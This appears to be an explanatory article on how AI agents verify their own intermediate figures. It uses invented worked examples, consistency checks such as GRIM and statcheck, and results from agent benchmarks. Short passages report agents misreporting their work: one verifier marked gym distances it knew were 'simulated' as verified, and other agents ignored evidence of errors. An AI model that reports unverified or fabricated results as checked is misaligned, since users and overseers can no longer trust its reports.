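# Self-verification in AI agents: how well they check their own intermediate results

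## What does it mean for an agent to check its own result?

Self-verification means that an AI agent checks its own work while it carries out a task. An agent here is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line, a code interpreter or a search engine. The model alone only produces text. A program around it, the scaffold, gives it instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the output. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this program the harness and define an agentic language model as the model and harness together.

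Much of the research on self-verification concerns finished work, such as a repaired program. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work through a command line. It defines self-verification as the process by which such an agent determines whether its current solution satisfies the task or needs revision, often by running tests or inspecting files. But agents also calculate figures during a task, which they use in later steps and report. Whether an agent tests those figures is a separate question from whether it tests its code.

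In an invented example, a shop changed its packaging on 1 March and asks an agent whether returns have fallen since. The agent finds a file of 4,000 orders and writes a script that splits them into orders before and after that date and counts the returns in each group. The script prints 160 returns in 2,000 orders for the old packaging, or 8.0 percent, and 60 returns in 1,500 orders for the new, or 4.0 percent. The agent uses the lower rate to estimate a year's savings and reports that the new packaging has halved returns. The full record of the run, including the model's text, its tool calls and their outputs, is called the trajectory. The two rates are intermediate results, which are values the agent produces during the run and uses in later steps or in its report.

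The conclusion is wrong. In April the shop's checkout system began writing dates in another format. The script could not read them and turned each one into a missing value. Because a missing date is neither before nor after 1 March, the count left out 500 orders, all with the new packaging, and customers had returned 100 of them. With those orders restored, the new packaging has 160 returns in 2,000 orders, or 8.0 percent, the same as the old rate. A wrong value that arrives in the expected form, with no failed command or error message, is called a silent error.

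### Instrument audits and result audits

The agent could have tested its script on a small file with known answers, but the script would have passed if that file used only one date format. The agent could also have added its two groups, 2,000 and 1,500, and compared the sum with the 4,000 orders in the file. The difference of 500 reveals the error even to someone who doesn't suspect the dates.

Testing the script is an instrument audit, which checks the code, tool, data file or scoring script used to produce a result. Adding up the groups is a result audit, which checks whether the result itself is possible, whether a second computation reproduces it and whether it agrees with the agent's other results. A result audit is a self-reconciliation when the agent compares its own figures with one another and accounts for every difference. This requires adjacent figures, which are figures in the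 same report related by arithmetic or definition, such as a total and its parts.

The same distinction exists in any laboratory with a balance. Suppose a technician calibrates the balance, weighs a sample at 43.9 grams, then divides it into four portions and weighs each. The recorded weights are 12.1, 9.8, 11.4 and 16.0 grams, which add up to 49.3. The balance is accurate, but the technician wrote 16.0 instead of 10.6. Adding up the portions reveals this error, which calibration could not have found. But addition would not reveal that a balance reads 10 percent heavy, because the portions would still add up to the whole. Laboratories therefore do both kinds of check. BMTA's *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Ensuring the Validity of Results* (2021), a commentary by a member of the group that drafted this international laboratory standard, lists the activities that the standard suggests. They include functional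 checks of measuring equipment, review of reported results, and correlation of results for different characteristics of one item.

"Instrument audit" and "result audit" are working terms, and research on agents appears to have no settled names for them. *Logical AI OS* (2026), which describes a software layer that governs how models follow instructions, comes close to the idea of an instrument audit because it treats its own checking script as an instrument and includes a section on calibrating it.

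Financial auditing has the closest established pair of checks. PCAOB's *AS 2301*, a standard of the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, divides audit procedures into tests of controls and substantive procedures. O'Reilly's *AU-C 330 Performing Audit Procedures in Response to Assessed Risks* defines a test of controls as one that evaluates how well a company's controls prevent or catch misstatements, and a substantive procedure as one that looks for the misstatements themselves. The PCAOB standard requires auditors to perform substantive procedures for every significant account, however low they judge the risk. These procedures must include reconciling the financial statements with the underlying records. Auditors also may not infer that a control works from finding no misstatements. Under the standard, substantive procedures alone may be insufficient when important information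 exists only in electronic form. The parallel with agents is loose in one respect, because a control prevents or catches misstatements in the accounts, while an agent's script produces the figures.

Engineers who simulate the flow of air and liquids make a similar distinction. The NPARC Alliance's *Verification Assessment* separates verifying a code, which means finding and removing its errors, from verifying a calculation, which means estimating how accurate one answer is. This distinction fits less well here because it places consistency checks, such as whether as much mass leaves a duct as enters it, under verifying the code, although the engineer performs them on the output.

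### Five stages of a check

A self-check fires when the agent starts it without being told to at that point, or when a check built into its program flags a problem. To correct a wrong result, the check must also test the right property and use evidence that could expose the error. The agent must then interpret the outcome correctly and change something in response.

Luo and colleagues show a run in which an agent did all of this. The task was to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The agent wrote a full proof and ran it through Coq's compiler, which rejected line 13. The agent worked out that it had used the induction hypothesis in the wrong direction, replaced the faulty lines and compiled the file again, this time without an error. This is an easy case because the compiler tests almost exactly what the task requires and its result leaves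 little room for interpretation, whereas no such program exists for checking a return rate.

In the packaging run, the agent never adds up its two groups, so no result audit takes place. Luo and colleagues count a check only if the agent actively obtains outside evidence about its solution; declaring the work complete does not qualify. The ten agents they tested almost always started such a check, but missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions. These checks covered whole solutions, and an agent that runs its finished program may still leave the figures inside it untested.

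A check can also run but test the wrong thing. The agent might confirm that its script ran to the end and that both rates lie between 0 and 100 percent. Both checks would pass even though the rates are wrong. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), which sets out a procedure for auditing research results that AI systems produce, lists such problems by type of tool. A symbolic algebra system can confirm a formula in particular instances without proving it in general. With a numerical solver, an agent may wrongly take a status code as proof of success. For statistics, the problems include the choice of data and the exclusions, such as the 500 missing orders.

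Another difficulty is finding independent evidence. Rerunning the same script on the same file yields 4.0 percent again, because the second run has the same fault as the first. BMTA explains that if everyone in a laboratory follows the same flawed written procedure, comparisons inside the laboratory will not reveal the flaw, so the standard also requires outside comparisons. NPARC Alliance recommends comparing the results of two simulation codes but warns that verification is "not a democratic activity", since one of the codes may be inaccurate. The comparison is stronger when the codes use different numerical methods. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* applies the same idea to AI work by keeping the builders' reasoning out of the audit, so that nobody reuses it as evidence.

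Someone then has to interpret the outcome, and the check itself may be wrong. In *Logical AI OS*, two AI models audited a sample of 214 verdicts from the paper's checking script. In 94 of these, the script had ruled that an answer violated a request about its structure, such as the number of items in a list. By the first auditor's count, only 30 of the 94 were right. Another 49 were measurement errors by the script, which had failed to recognize numbered lists as lists, among other things, and 15 rested on a misreading of the prompt. The two auditors agreed on whether the script was right in 87.4 percent of the full sample, so the exact counts are uncertain, but most of the 94 verdicts still appear to have been wrong.

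An agent can spoil good work by trusting a false alarm. *Vestrum* (2026), a study of scaffold design, tried an auditor that re-examined every finished answer on a test of agents' memory. The auditor rewrote 82 of 120 answers, repairing 5 and breaking 9. In an example from *ClawLoop* (2026), a paper on training agents from their own runs, the agent handled a false alarm better. It first recomputed a sum term by term, got 6984.997 and confirmed that this rounds to the 6985.00 it had reported. A second check then flagged an error in the sort order of its table. The agent investigated, found that the table was correct and left it unchanged. Its checking script had rejected equal values outright, when it should have tested whether the table listed them alphabetically.

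Finally, when a check correctly finds an error, the agent has to act on it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 19 of them, an agent acknowledged evidence that something was wrong but carried on as before. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

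Three measures describe how a check performs. The detection rate is the share of wrong results that the check flags as wrong. Pass reliability is the share of passed results that are in fact correct, and the repair rate is the share of detected errors that the agent then corrects. Luo and colleagues define them for whole solutions. They write y_c for the correctness of the agent's first complete solution and y_f for that of its final one (1 if correct, 0 if not), and z for the outcome of the agent's own check:

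- detection rate = Pr(z = error | y_c = 0)
- pass reliability = Pr(y_c = 1 | z = no error)
- repair rate = Pr(y_f = 1 | y_c = 0, z = error)

The outcome z can also be "unresolved", for example when a check times out. To find y_c, the researchers replayed each run in a fresh environment up to the first complete solution and ran the benchmark's official test at that point.

When an agent is wrong more often, a result that passes its check is less likely to be correct. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a check flags 60 percent of wrong results and passes 95 percent of correct ones. If 40 of 100 results are wrong, the check passes 16 wrong results and 57 correct ones, so 78 percent of the results it passes are correct. If 80 of 100 are wrong, the same check passes 32 wrong results and 19 correct ones, so only 37 percent of the results it passes are correct.

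### Errors that later steps inherit

A wrong figure in the last step of a run affects only one line of the report, but the 4.0 percent rate came earlier, and both the savings estimate and the recommendation depend on it. Comparing these later results would not reveal the error, because they all derive from the same rate and so agree with one another. Only the order counts from before the rate still contradict it. Ordinary software safeguards do not help much either. Wang and colleagues point out that an integrity check can confirm that a stored item is intact, but an intact item in an agent's memory can still be wrong.

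In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how long such errors stay hidden. They and their annotators reviewed 1,184 failed runs of coding agents, with a median length of 27 steps. The error that determined the failure came at a median of step 7. By about step 12, half of the runs had passed the point after which they never correctly recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16.

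In one of these runs, which used GPT-5, a command to enter a code repository failed at step 2 without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and built a whole website in the wrong directory. It got its first error message at step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository. Checking the current directory at step 3 would have shown that the command had failed.

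The models in this study date from 2025. The annotators identified the decisive errors in hindsight, so those errors may look more avoidable than they were at the time. An early error also doesn't always cause a run to fail. Zhao and colleagues found that in 71 percent of the successful runs, agents had recovered from at least one error.

The trajectory often already contains the evidence needed to correct an error. Wang and colleagues found that in 68 of the 95 failed runs they studied, an observation or message contradicted the error before the failure, but an agent acted on it in only 7 of those. These numbers are provisional because a language model annotated the runs, which were older public ones, and the researchers report no measure of its agreement with human annotators.

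### Self-correction before agents, 2022 to 2024

Most early research on self-checking concerned models that answered questions without tools. In 2022, researchers at Google proposed self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times by different chains of reasoning and the most frequent answer is used. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), one model drafts an answer, then repeatedly criticizes and rewrites it. Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024) that models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Other researchers of the period supplied that feedback by connecting the model to a search engine or a Python interpreter. Today's agents can get it themselves by running code and reading the output, but the feedback depends on the error. A Python interpreter stops with an error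 message at a division by zero, but in the packaging run it prints 4.0 percent with no error message.

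## How can reported figures be checked against one another?

In another invented example, a company tests two versions of a sign-up form and an agent analyses the results. The agent reports that it read 1,240 records, dropped 60 incomplete ones ("5.6%") and analysed the remaining 1,180, of which 702 came from form A and 508 from form B. It gives the share of visitors who finished signing up as 41 percent for form A, 55 percent for form B and 58 percent overall. The script ran without an error, and other programs can read the output file. Yet 60 is 4.8 percent of 1,240, not 5.6 percent, the two groups add up to 1,210, not 1,180, and an overall rate cannot be higher than the rates of both groups.

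A reader with a calculator could find all three contradictions without opening the data. The agent, or a program outside it, could check the report the same way. The easiest result audits compare one figure with limits known in advance. Many others need only the rest of the report, while the hardest need the raw data or a second source.

### Bounds and units

Some values are impossible whatever the data contain. A share of a group lies between 0 and 100 percent, a count is a whole number, and a subset is never larger than the set it comes from. Units impose limits too, since a monthly rate must be converted before it can be added to a yearly one. Checking these limits catches gross errors, such as a negative duration caused by swapping the start and end times. In *The GRIM test*, Brown and Heathers (2016) examined published psychology papers and found an impossible difference of 1.5 between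 two whole-number ratings in one of the underlying data sets.

Every figure in the sign-up report passes. A rate of 58 percent is possible in itself, and 1,180 is less than 1,240.

### Totals and parts

If every item belongs to exactly one part, the parts add up to the total. The 60 dropped records and 1,180 analysed records add up to the total of 1,240, but the two groups add up to 30 more than the 1,180 records they came from.

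That difference doesn't show which number is wrong. Form A may have had 672 records, or form B 478, or the script may have dropped only 30 records. Both group sizes could also be right. If 30 visitors saw both forms and the script counted them in each group, the report only lacks a sentence explaining the overlap. Self-reconciliation therefore requires the agent to explain a difference as well as notice it.

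Parts can also be wrong even when they add up to the correct total. If the script had put 40 of form A's records under form B, the sum would not have changed.

In a long document, finding the figures that should agree can be harder than comparing them. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025) deals with company reports that repeat the same figure in several tables, such as the mining company BHP's 2024 annual report. It divides the work into matching, which finds the entries that refer to the same fact, and comparison, which tests whether they are equal. Simple rules are enough for comparison, so the paper concentrates on matching. Two tables may both list "revenue", for example, but for different years or different parts of the company. An agent that checks its own report probably has an easier task, because its script shows how the figures relate. The agent can also compare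 its written conclusion with its own table, since the two can contradict each other.

### Percentages and counts

To check a percentage, the agent divides the count by its base, the number that the percentage is a share of. Here 60 dropped records out of 1,240 is 4.8 percent, not the reported 5.6 percent. Using the wrong base is a common cause of such errors, but 60 is 5.1 percent of the 1,180 analysed records. It is 5.6 percent only of a base between 1,062 and 1,081, and the report contains no such number. If the count were wrong instead, 69 or 70 records would have been dropped, and the 1,180 would be wrong too. The percentage is therefore the most likely error, since the three counts agree with one another.

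This check cannot detect a wrong count if the percentage was correctly calculated from it. If the script should have dropped 90 records but dropped 60, a report of "60 (4.8%)" still passes.

Sometimes a report gives a percentage or an average without the count used to calculate it. Brown and Heathers devised a check for this case called GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means). It relies on the fact that the mean of N whole numbers must be a whole number divided by N. Suppose 28 people rate a product in whole points and a report gives their mean rating as 3.45. Multiplying 3.45 by 28 gives 96.6, so the nearest possible totals are 96 and 97. But 96/28 rounds to 3.43 and 97/28 rounds to 3.46, so no set of 28 whole-number ratings has a mean that rounds to 3.45.

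For a mean M reported to D decimal places, the test is:

- multiply M by N and round to the nearest whole number, T
- divide T by N and round to D decimal places
- if the result differs from M, the mean and the sample size are inconsistent

The test works best for small groups. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit endings can occur, so the test catches about 72 percent of random errors in the decimals. With 75 people, it catches about a quarter. It is more likely to catch at least one error when there are several. Brown and Heathers calculate that if someone mistypes six means from groups of 75, all six will pass only 17.8 percent of the time. With 100 or more people, every two-digit ending is possible, so the test cannot find an error in a mean with two decimals. A percentage with one decimal is equivalent to a fraction with three, so for percentages the test works for groups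 of up to 1,000.

The sign-up report gives its success rates as whole percentages of 702 and 508 people, so GRIM cannot detect an error in them. Any number of successes from 285 to 291 out of 702 would round to 41 percent. Had the agent reported 41.1 percent, the test would have found an error, because 288 successes are 41.0 percent and 289 are 41.2 percent. An extra decimal therefore makes a figure easier to check, and stating the count helps even more.

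GRIM can also raise false alarms. If a score averages three questions, it can fall between whole numbers, so the test must use three times the number of people as N. Brown and Heathers overlooked this in one article and mistook correct means for errors. Rounding can cause false alarms too. A total of 275 points from 88 people gives a mean of exactly 3.125, which most people round to 3.13 but the programming language R rounds to 3.12. Brown and Heathers accept either value. Their 2016 preprint, which introduced the test, mistakenly gives the total in this example as 297, but dividing 297 by 88 gives 3.375. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a commentary that has not been peer reviewed, discusses other misuses from journal debates and from PubPeer, a site where readers comment on published papers.

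### Averages and subgroups

When two groups do not overlap and together contain everyone, the overall rate is an average of the group rates, weighted by group size:

overall rate = (n_A × p_A + n_B × p_B) / (n_A + n_B)

Here n is the size of a group and p is its success rate. The result must lie between the two group rates, so an overall rate of 58 percent is impossible when the group rates are 41 and 55 percent. With the reported group sizes, the formula gives 46.9 percent. It still gives about 47 percent if either group is 30 records smaller, so the agent can correct the overall rate before finding out what happened to those records.

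Even if some visitors saw both forms, that would not explain the 58 percent either. Allowing for rounding, form A had at most 291 successes and form B at most 281. If every success came from a different visitor, the total would still be only 48.5 percent of 1,180.

Checking only that the overall rate lies between the group rates would miss a common mistake. Someone who ignores the group sizes and averages 41 and 55 percent gets 48 percent, which is within the allowed range but wrong. The full formula catches this error. Neither check helps when the rates measure different things, for example if the overall rate counts people and the group rates count visits.

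### Figures tied by a statistical formula

The same approach works for any figures that a formula connects. Psychology papers usually report a statistical test as three numbers: a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size), and a p-value. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. The first two numbers determine the p-value, so statcheck, an R package, can extract all three from an article and recalculate it.

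*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* applied the program statcheck to more than 250,000 p-values from eight journals. In half of the papers that used significance tests, one or more of the printed p-values did not match the value that statcheck recalculated. In one paper in eight, the inconsistency may have changed the statistical conclusion. In *The validity of the tool statcheck*, the program detected 85.3 to 100 percent of inconsistencies, depending on its settings, and passed 96.0 to 100 percent of consistent results.

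One-tailed tests, which look for an effect in one direction only, are a known source of false alarms. As *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do* explains, if the effect goes the other way, the correct p-value is 1 − p/2, where p is the ordinary two-tailed value. statcheck doesn't account for this case and flags the correct value as an error. Results that researchers have statistically corrected can also cause false alarms. statcheck treats the p-value as the wrong number, but the error may be in the test statistic or the degrees of freedom.

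Combining several checks can help locate an error. In an example from Brown and Heathers, two groups of 44 people have means of 5.36 and 4.77, and the test statistic is 2.31. Suppose the researcher types 5.63 for the first mean. GRIM shows that 44 whole-number ratings cannot have this mean. Recalculating the test statistic from the mistyped mean gives 3.36 instead of the reported 2.31, which suggests that the researcher analysed the data correctly and made the mistake when copying the mean. statcheck alone would not detect the error, because it doesn't use the means.

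### Recomputation from the raw data

Comparing the figures in a report can show that they disagree, but finding the cause often requires the underlying data. Brown and Heathers looked through 260 psychology articles and could apply GRIM to 71. In 36 of these, at least one mean or percentage was impossible. They requested the data for the 21 articles with the more serious problems, and for nine they received the data or enough information to check the figures. They confirmed reporting errors in all nine.

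The causes varied. In one study, a spreadsheet formula selected the wrong cells and included one group's mean in the other group's calculation as if it were a participant's value. Some authors had misstated the sample size, counted participants in the reported total whom they had left out of the analysis, or copied wrong numbers from their statistics software. Several of these errors left the original data intact, so recomputing the figures was enough to find them.

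An agent usually has its data file at hand and doesn't have to ask anyone for it. In the sign-up example, it could write new code to recount the records for each form, count the distinct visitors and look for people who appear under both forms. Recomputation catches errors in processing and copying, but not records missing from the file or a misunderstanding of the data that carries over into the new code.

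### A second derivation

The most demanding check is to work out the same figure again using another method or other evidence. For the sign-up test, the agent could compare the number of successes in its file with the number of new accounts in the company's customer database. This can expose a wrong file or a misread column, which no comparison within the report would find.

To check a figure against a second source, an agent needs access to that source and has to judge whether the two numbers should agree. If the agent counted sign-ups in a file, for example, a database of accounts might correctly give a higher number because it also includes people who signed up by telephone. The second source must also be independent, and the database would not be independent if its accounts were imported from the same file.

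### Agents with reconciliation as their assigned task

Agents have trouble with such a derivation even when it is their whole task. *Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial work, includes an auditing task with 67 cases from 50 filings by US companies. The filings use XBRL, a format that labels every figure for computers and records which figures add up to which others, and with what weights. Each case names a filing, a quantity and a period. The agent has to submit the value the company reported and a value it reconstructs from the related figures. It can search the filing and the official list of accounting terms, but has to work out which figures to use.

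The researchers used automated data-quality warnings to help select the filings, but did not show these warnings to the agents. They tested six models in each of five scaffolds and ran each of the 30 combinations three times. An answer counted as correct only if it had the required form and both values were right. The highest-scoring combination, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, solved 54.7 percent of the cases, and the lowest-scoring, Claude Code with Qwen3.5-9B, solved 13.9 percent.

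| Model and scaffold | Correct | Invalid form | Wrong reported value | Wrong reconstructed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Code | 54.7% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 39.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, ReAct | 49.8% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, OpenClaw | 46.8% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 33.3% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 63.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ReAct | 15.9% | 59.2% | 0.0% | 24.9% |
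| Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Code | 13.9% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 84.1% |

Most failures came from the reconstruction, while errors in looking up the reported value accounted for at most 3.5 percent of cases across all 30 combinations. DeepSeek-V3.2, however, did poorly in ReAct, a minimal scaffold, mostly because it submitted answers in an invalid form, so that score is weak evidence of its ability to reconcile figures.

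An agent that reconstructs a value incorrectly may report a discrepancy that doesn't exist, or accept a reported value that is wrong. Peng and colleagues did not measure how often either happens. Their sample is also small, and selecting cases by data-quality warnings may have made them harder than ordinary filings. The models date from December 2025 to June 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Agents do much better when the contradiction is visible in the document. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into copies of 30 recent scientific papers and asked AI systems to review them. The numerical errors ranged from a value whose second decimal differed between the abstract and the main text to percentages that added up to more than 100.

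On the 15 astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 55.8 percent of the numerical errors with no tools and a one-sentence request for a review. It found 79.1 percent with detailed instructions, and 91.1 percent with the same instructions in Claude Code, where it could write and run its own checks in Python. The margins of error run from about 8 to 15 percentage points, so the exact gains are uncertain. GPT-5.5, by contrast, found 80.0 percent with the one-sentence request and no tools, and detailed instructions made almost no difference. On the 15 machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 found 91.1 percent with detailed instructions and no tools.

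These rates may overstate the share of errors that agents would find in their own reports. Zubeldia and colleagues changed figures in finished papers written by other people, and most of the changes they describe created an inconsistency that a reader could find within the paper. An agent's own mistake may not create one.

### When wrong figures agree

Suppose the agent corrects the sign-up report. The agent now reports that it read 1,240 records, dropped 60 (4.8%) and analysed the remaining 1,180, of which 672 were for form A and 508 for form B. It gives success rates of 41% for form A, 55% for form B and 47% overall. All the figures in the report are consistent with one another, and the agent recommends form B.

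But the data file has a column called "abandoned", with a 1 for visitors who gave up and a 0 for those who finished, and the agent took 1 to mean success. The true success rates are 59 percent for form A, 45 percent for form B and 53 percent overall, so form A is better. The reported totals and weighted average are still consistent because the agent swapped successes and failures in every rate. Recounting the column with new code would repeat the error if the agent still took 1 to mean success. Checking the customer database could reveal it, because the report implies about 555 new accounts and the database would show about 625.

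Perfect agreement can be a warning sign. Statistics software calculates with unrounded means, so a reader who recalculates a test from the rounded means in a paper will often get a slightly different result. Brown and Heathers point out that when the result matches exactly but one of the means is impossible, someone may have made up the test statistic by entering the published means into a calculator. Language models make such fabrication easier. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), a paper on detecting invented tables, describes GRIM and statcheck as powerful when their assumptions hold, but notes that they were not designed for papers written entirely by a model, including the tables.

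## How often do agents check their work, and how many errors do they catch?

We don't know how often agents compare their own figures in the ways described above. Luo and colleagues studied a similar question: how often command-line agents check a complete solution, and how often their verdict is right.

To measure how many errors agents catch, the researchers had to find out whether the solution was correct when the agent checked it. The trajectory alone doesn't show this, because a passing test looks the same whether the solution is correct or the test missed an error. The final score doesn't show it either, because the agent may have changed the solution after testing it.

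### Comparing the agent's verdict with the truth

The study used TerminalBench2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. Ten models attempted each task three times, and one trajectory was lost, leaving 2,669.

Three language models then served as judges and looked in each trajectory for the first complete solution, the earliest point at which the agent could have submitted its work for grading. A finished program counts even if it gives the wrong answer, but a plan or an unfinished draft doesn't. The judges named the exact tool call that completed the solution, because an agent often writes and tests a program within one step. They found a complete solution in 96 percent of the trajectories.

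The judges also recorded whether the first round of checks after that point exposed an error, exposed no error or gave no usable result. A round ended when the agent changed the solution in response to what it had found. The judges did not see the benchmark's score.

Finally, the researchers replayed the runs up to the first complete solution and ran the benchmark's official test, which worked in 2,498 of 2,549 attempts.

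In an example from the paper, an agent has to write a script that waits for a database to start. Its first solution uses its own code to split the database's address into parts. The agent then tries an address that includes a port number, and the error message shows that the script has mistaken the host and port for the database's name. The agent replaces the faulty code and tests the script again. In the study's terms, the check detected an error and the agent repaired it.

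### Results for ten agents

| Measure | Mean | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Checks started, as a share of complete first solutions | 99.53% | 98.1–100% |
| Checks with a usable outcome | 99.36% | 98.8–100% |
| Detection rate: wrong solutions that the check flagged | 61.43% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Error signals that were correct | 92.65% | 85.5–98.7% |
| Correct solutions that passed the check | 90.25% | 86.8–93.1% |
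| Pass reliability: passed solutions that were correct | 51.52% | 29.8–67.3% |
| Repair rate: detected errors that the agent then corrected | 49.36% | 23.7–75.7% |

Agents almost always started a check, but the first round of checks missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions. When a check did signal an error, it was right 92.65 percent of the time. That figure is less impressive given that about 68 percent of first solutions were wrong, so an agent that flagged solutions at random would have been right about 68 percent of the time.

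Agents got more answers right by continuing to work after their first solution. On average, 31.9 percent of first solutions were correct, compared with 57.3 percent of final ones, a gain of 25.4 percentage points. The gain ranged from 14.6 points for Qwen3.5-9B to 36.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The true gain is probably somewhat larger, because the figure for first solutions leaves out runs that never reached a complete solution, while the figure for final solutions includes them.

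Repairs to errors exposed in the first round account for only part of this gain, an average of 18.5 points across models. For each model, this contribution is the share of wrong first solutions multiplied by the detection rate and the repair rate. The other 7 points or so must come from wrong solutions that the first round did not flag. Agents may have found these errors later or removed them while improving something else, and the judges may have mislabelled some checks. Agents therefore probably catch more than 61 percent of their wrong first solutions over a whole run.

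### What a passed check is worth

Pass reliability depends on three numbers: the share of solutions that are correct (a), the share of correct solutions that the check passes (c), and the share of wrong solutions that it misses (m).

pass reliability = (a × c) / (a × c + (1 − a) × m)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 first solutions are correct, which is close to the study's average. The check passes 90.25 percent of the correct solutions, or 271, and 38.6 percent of the 700 wrong ones, or 270. A solution that passes therefore has about a 50 percent chance of being correct.

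This calculation counts unresolved checks of wrong solutions as passes, which matters little because fewer than 1 percent of checks were unresolved. It also uses averages over ten models, so its result is approximate. With the measured average of 31.93 percent correct solutions, the formula gives 52.3 percent. Luo and colleagues calculated pass reliability for each model and then averaged the results, which gave 51.52 percent.

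Even so, a pass is some evidence that a solution is correct. A first solution had a 32 percent chance of being correct before the check, about 52 percent after a pass, and about 7 percent after an error signal. With the same share of correct first solutions, the miss rate would have to fall from 38.6 percent to about 5 percent for a pass to mean a 90 percent chance of being correct. A pass on the existing check would also mean a 90 percent chance if 80 percent of first solutions were correct.

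### Stronger models flagged fewer of their errors

| Model | First solution correct | Detection rate | Pass reliability | Repair rate | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.9% | 71.5% | 43.9% | 25.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 42.2% | 32.7% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 24.8% | 62.8% | 44.7% | 36.1% | 47.9% |
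| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25.3% | 70.6% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 54.1% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| Opus-4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |

The four models with the most accurate first solutions flagged 52.5 percent of their wrong solutions on average, while the six Qwen models flagged 67.4 percent. The stronger models' mistakes may be harder to find, since a weaker model probably makes more of the obvious mistakes that any test exposes, such as a program that crashes. The difference therefore doesn't show that stronger models check less carefully. Comparing how well the models check would require giving them all the same wrong solutions, which this part of the study did not do.

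GPT-5.5, the stronger model, flagged only half of its wrong solutions, while Qwen3.5-9B flagged 70 percent of its own. A solution that passed GPT-5.5's check was still more than twice as likely to be correct as one that passed Qwen3.5-9B's, because far more of GPT-5.5's first solutions were correct.

Repair rates correlated almost perfectly with final accuracy (0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship). Luo and colleagues take this as a sign of how much recovery matters, and went on to train smaller models to check and repair their work. But the correlation doesn't show how much better repair alone would raise accuracy, because every successful repair also counts as a correct final solution, and a model that is better at a task is likely to be better at repairing its own attempts.

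### What counted as a check

Luo and colleagues told the judges to count very small checks, such as listing a directory to see whether a file is there, as well as larger ones, such as running a test suite. If a narrow check passes, the outcome is "no error", even if the check covers only one of the task's requirements.

Suppose the agent in the packaging example had written its two return rates to a file and then confirmed that the file existed. The judges would have recorded a passed check. The 99.53 percent figure therefore shows that agents almost always look at their work in some way, but not that they test whether it is right. Checks like the file check also lower the pass reliability, because a wrong solution passes them as easily as a correct one.

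Another rule may inflate the detection rate. The judges count an error as detected if the output of a check visibly contradicts the task, even when the agent doesn't notice at first. Some "detected" errors may therefore be ones the agent never noticed. The 49 percent repair rate is a share of all errors counted as detected, so agents may repair a larger share of the errors they do notice.

The judges' accuracy ranged from 77 to 87 percent on 20 trajectories with human-reviewed labels. To reduce the effect of individual mistakes, the study used a majority vote, which settled 96 percent of the trajectories. For the rest, it used the labels of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most accurate judge. GLM-5.2 was both a judge and one of the ten agents, but it had only one vote in three and no influence on the official test. Because of labelling mistakes, differences of a few points between models may mean little,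 but such mistakes are unlikely to explain the large gap between checks started and errors detected.

The official test can also be wrong. If the agent rightly approves a solution but the test rejects it, the study counts that as an error the agent missed. Harbor, the project that distributes the benchmark, changed 26 tasks between versions 2.0 and 2.1 to fix bugs, adjust time limits or computing resources, or make cheating harder. These changes probably made the test more reliable.

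### Did the scaffold prompt the checks?

All ten agents used the same scaffold, Terminus-2. If its instructions had required agents to check their work, the 99.53 percent figure would be weak evidence about the models. Harbor's *Terminus-2*, the official description, describes a simple design whose only tool is an interactive terminal session, and mentions no checking module. According to Luo and colleagues, the basic instructions don't include verifying a solution, running tests or inspecting files. This suggests that the models chose to run the checks themselves.

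The scaffold may still have prompted the agents to check their work. In *AutoSaddler*, a paper on improving scaffolds automatically, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) started from a Terminal-Bench 2.0 scaffold that doesn't advise the agent to verify its work but does ask, "Are you sure you want to mark the task as complete?" Terminus-2 probably asks something similar, because the instructions for Luo and colleagues' judges mention confirmation prompts. The prompt itself doesn't count as a check, but a test that the agent runs in response would.

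Task instructions can also require a check. In the Coq example, the task told the agent to compile the proof, so compiling it was both a check and part of the assignment. Luo and colleagues don't report how many checks the agents ran only after a confirmation prompt or because the task required them.

Checking looks much less universal under a stricter definition that counts only tasks in which an agent wrote at least one new Python test file. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, a study of six models that repaired bugs in real software projects. They used a different simple scaffold, whose instructions recommend testing edge cases. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4 percent of 500 tasks and MiniMax M2 in 98.6 percent.

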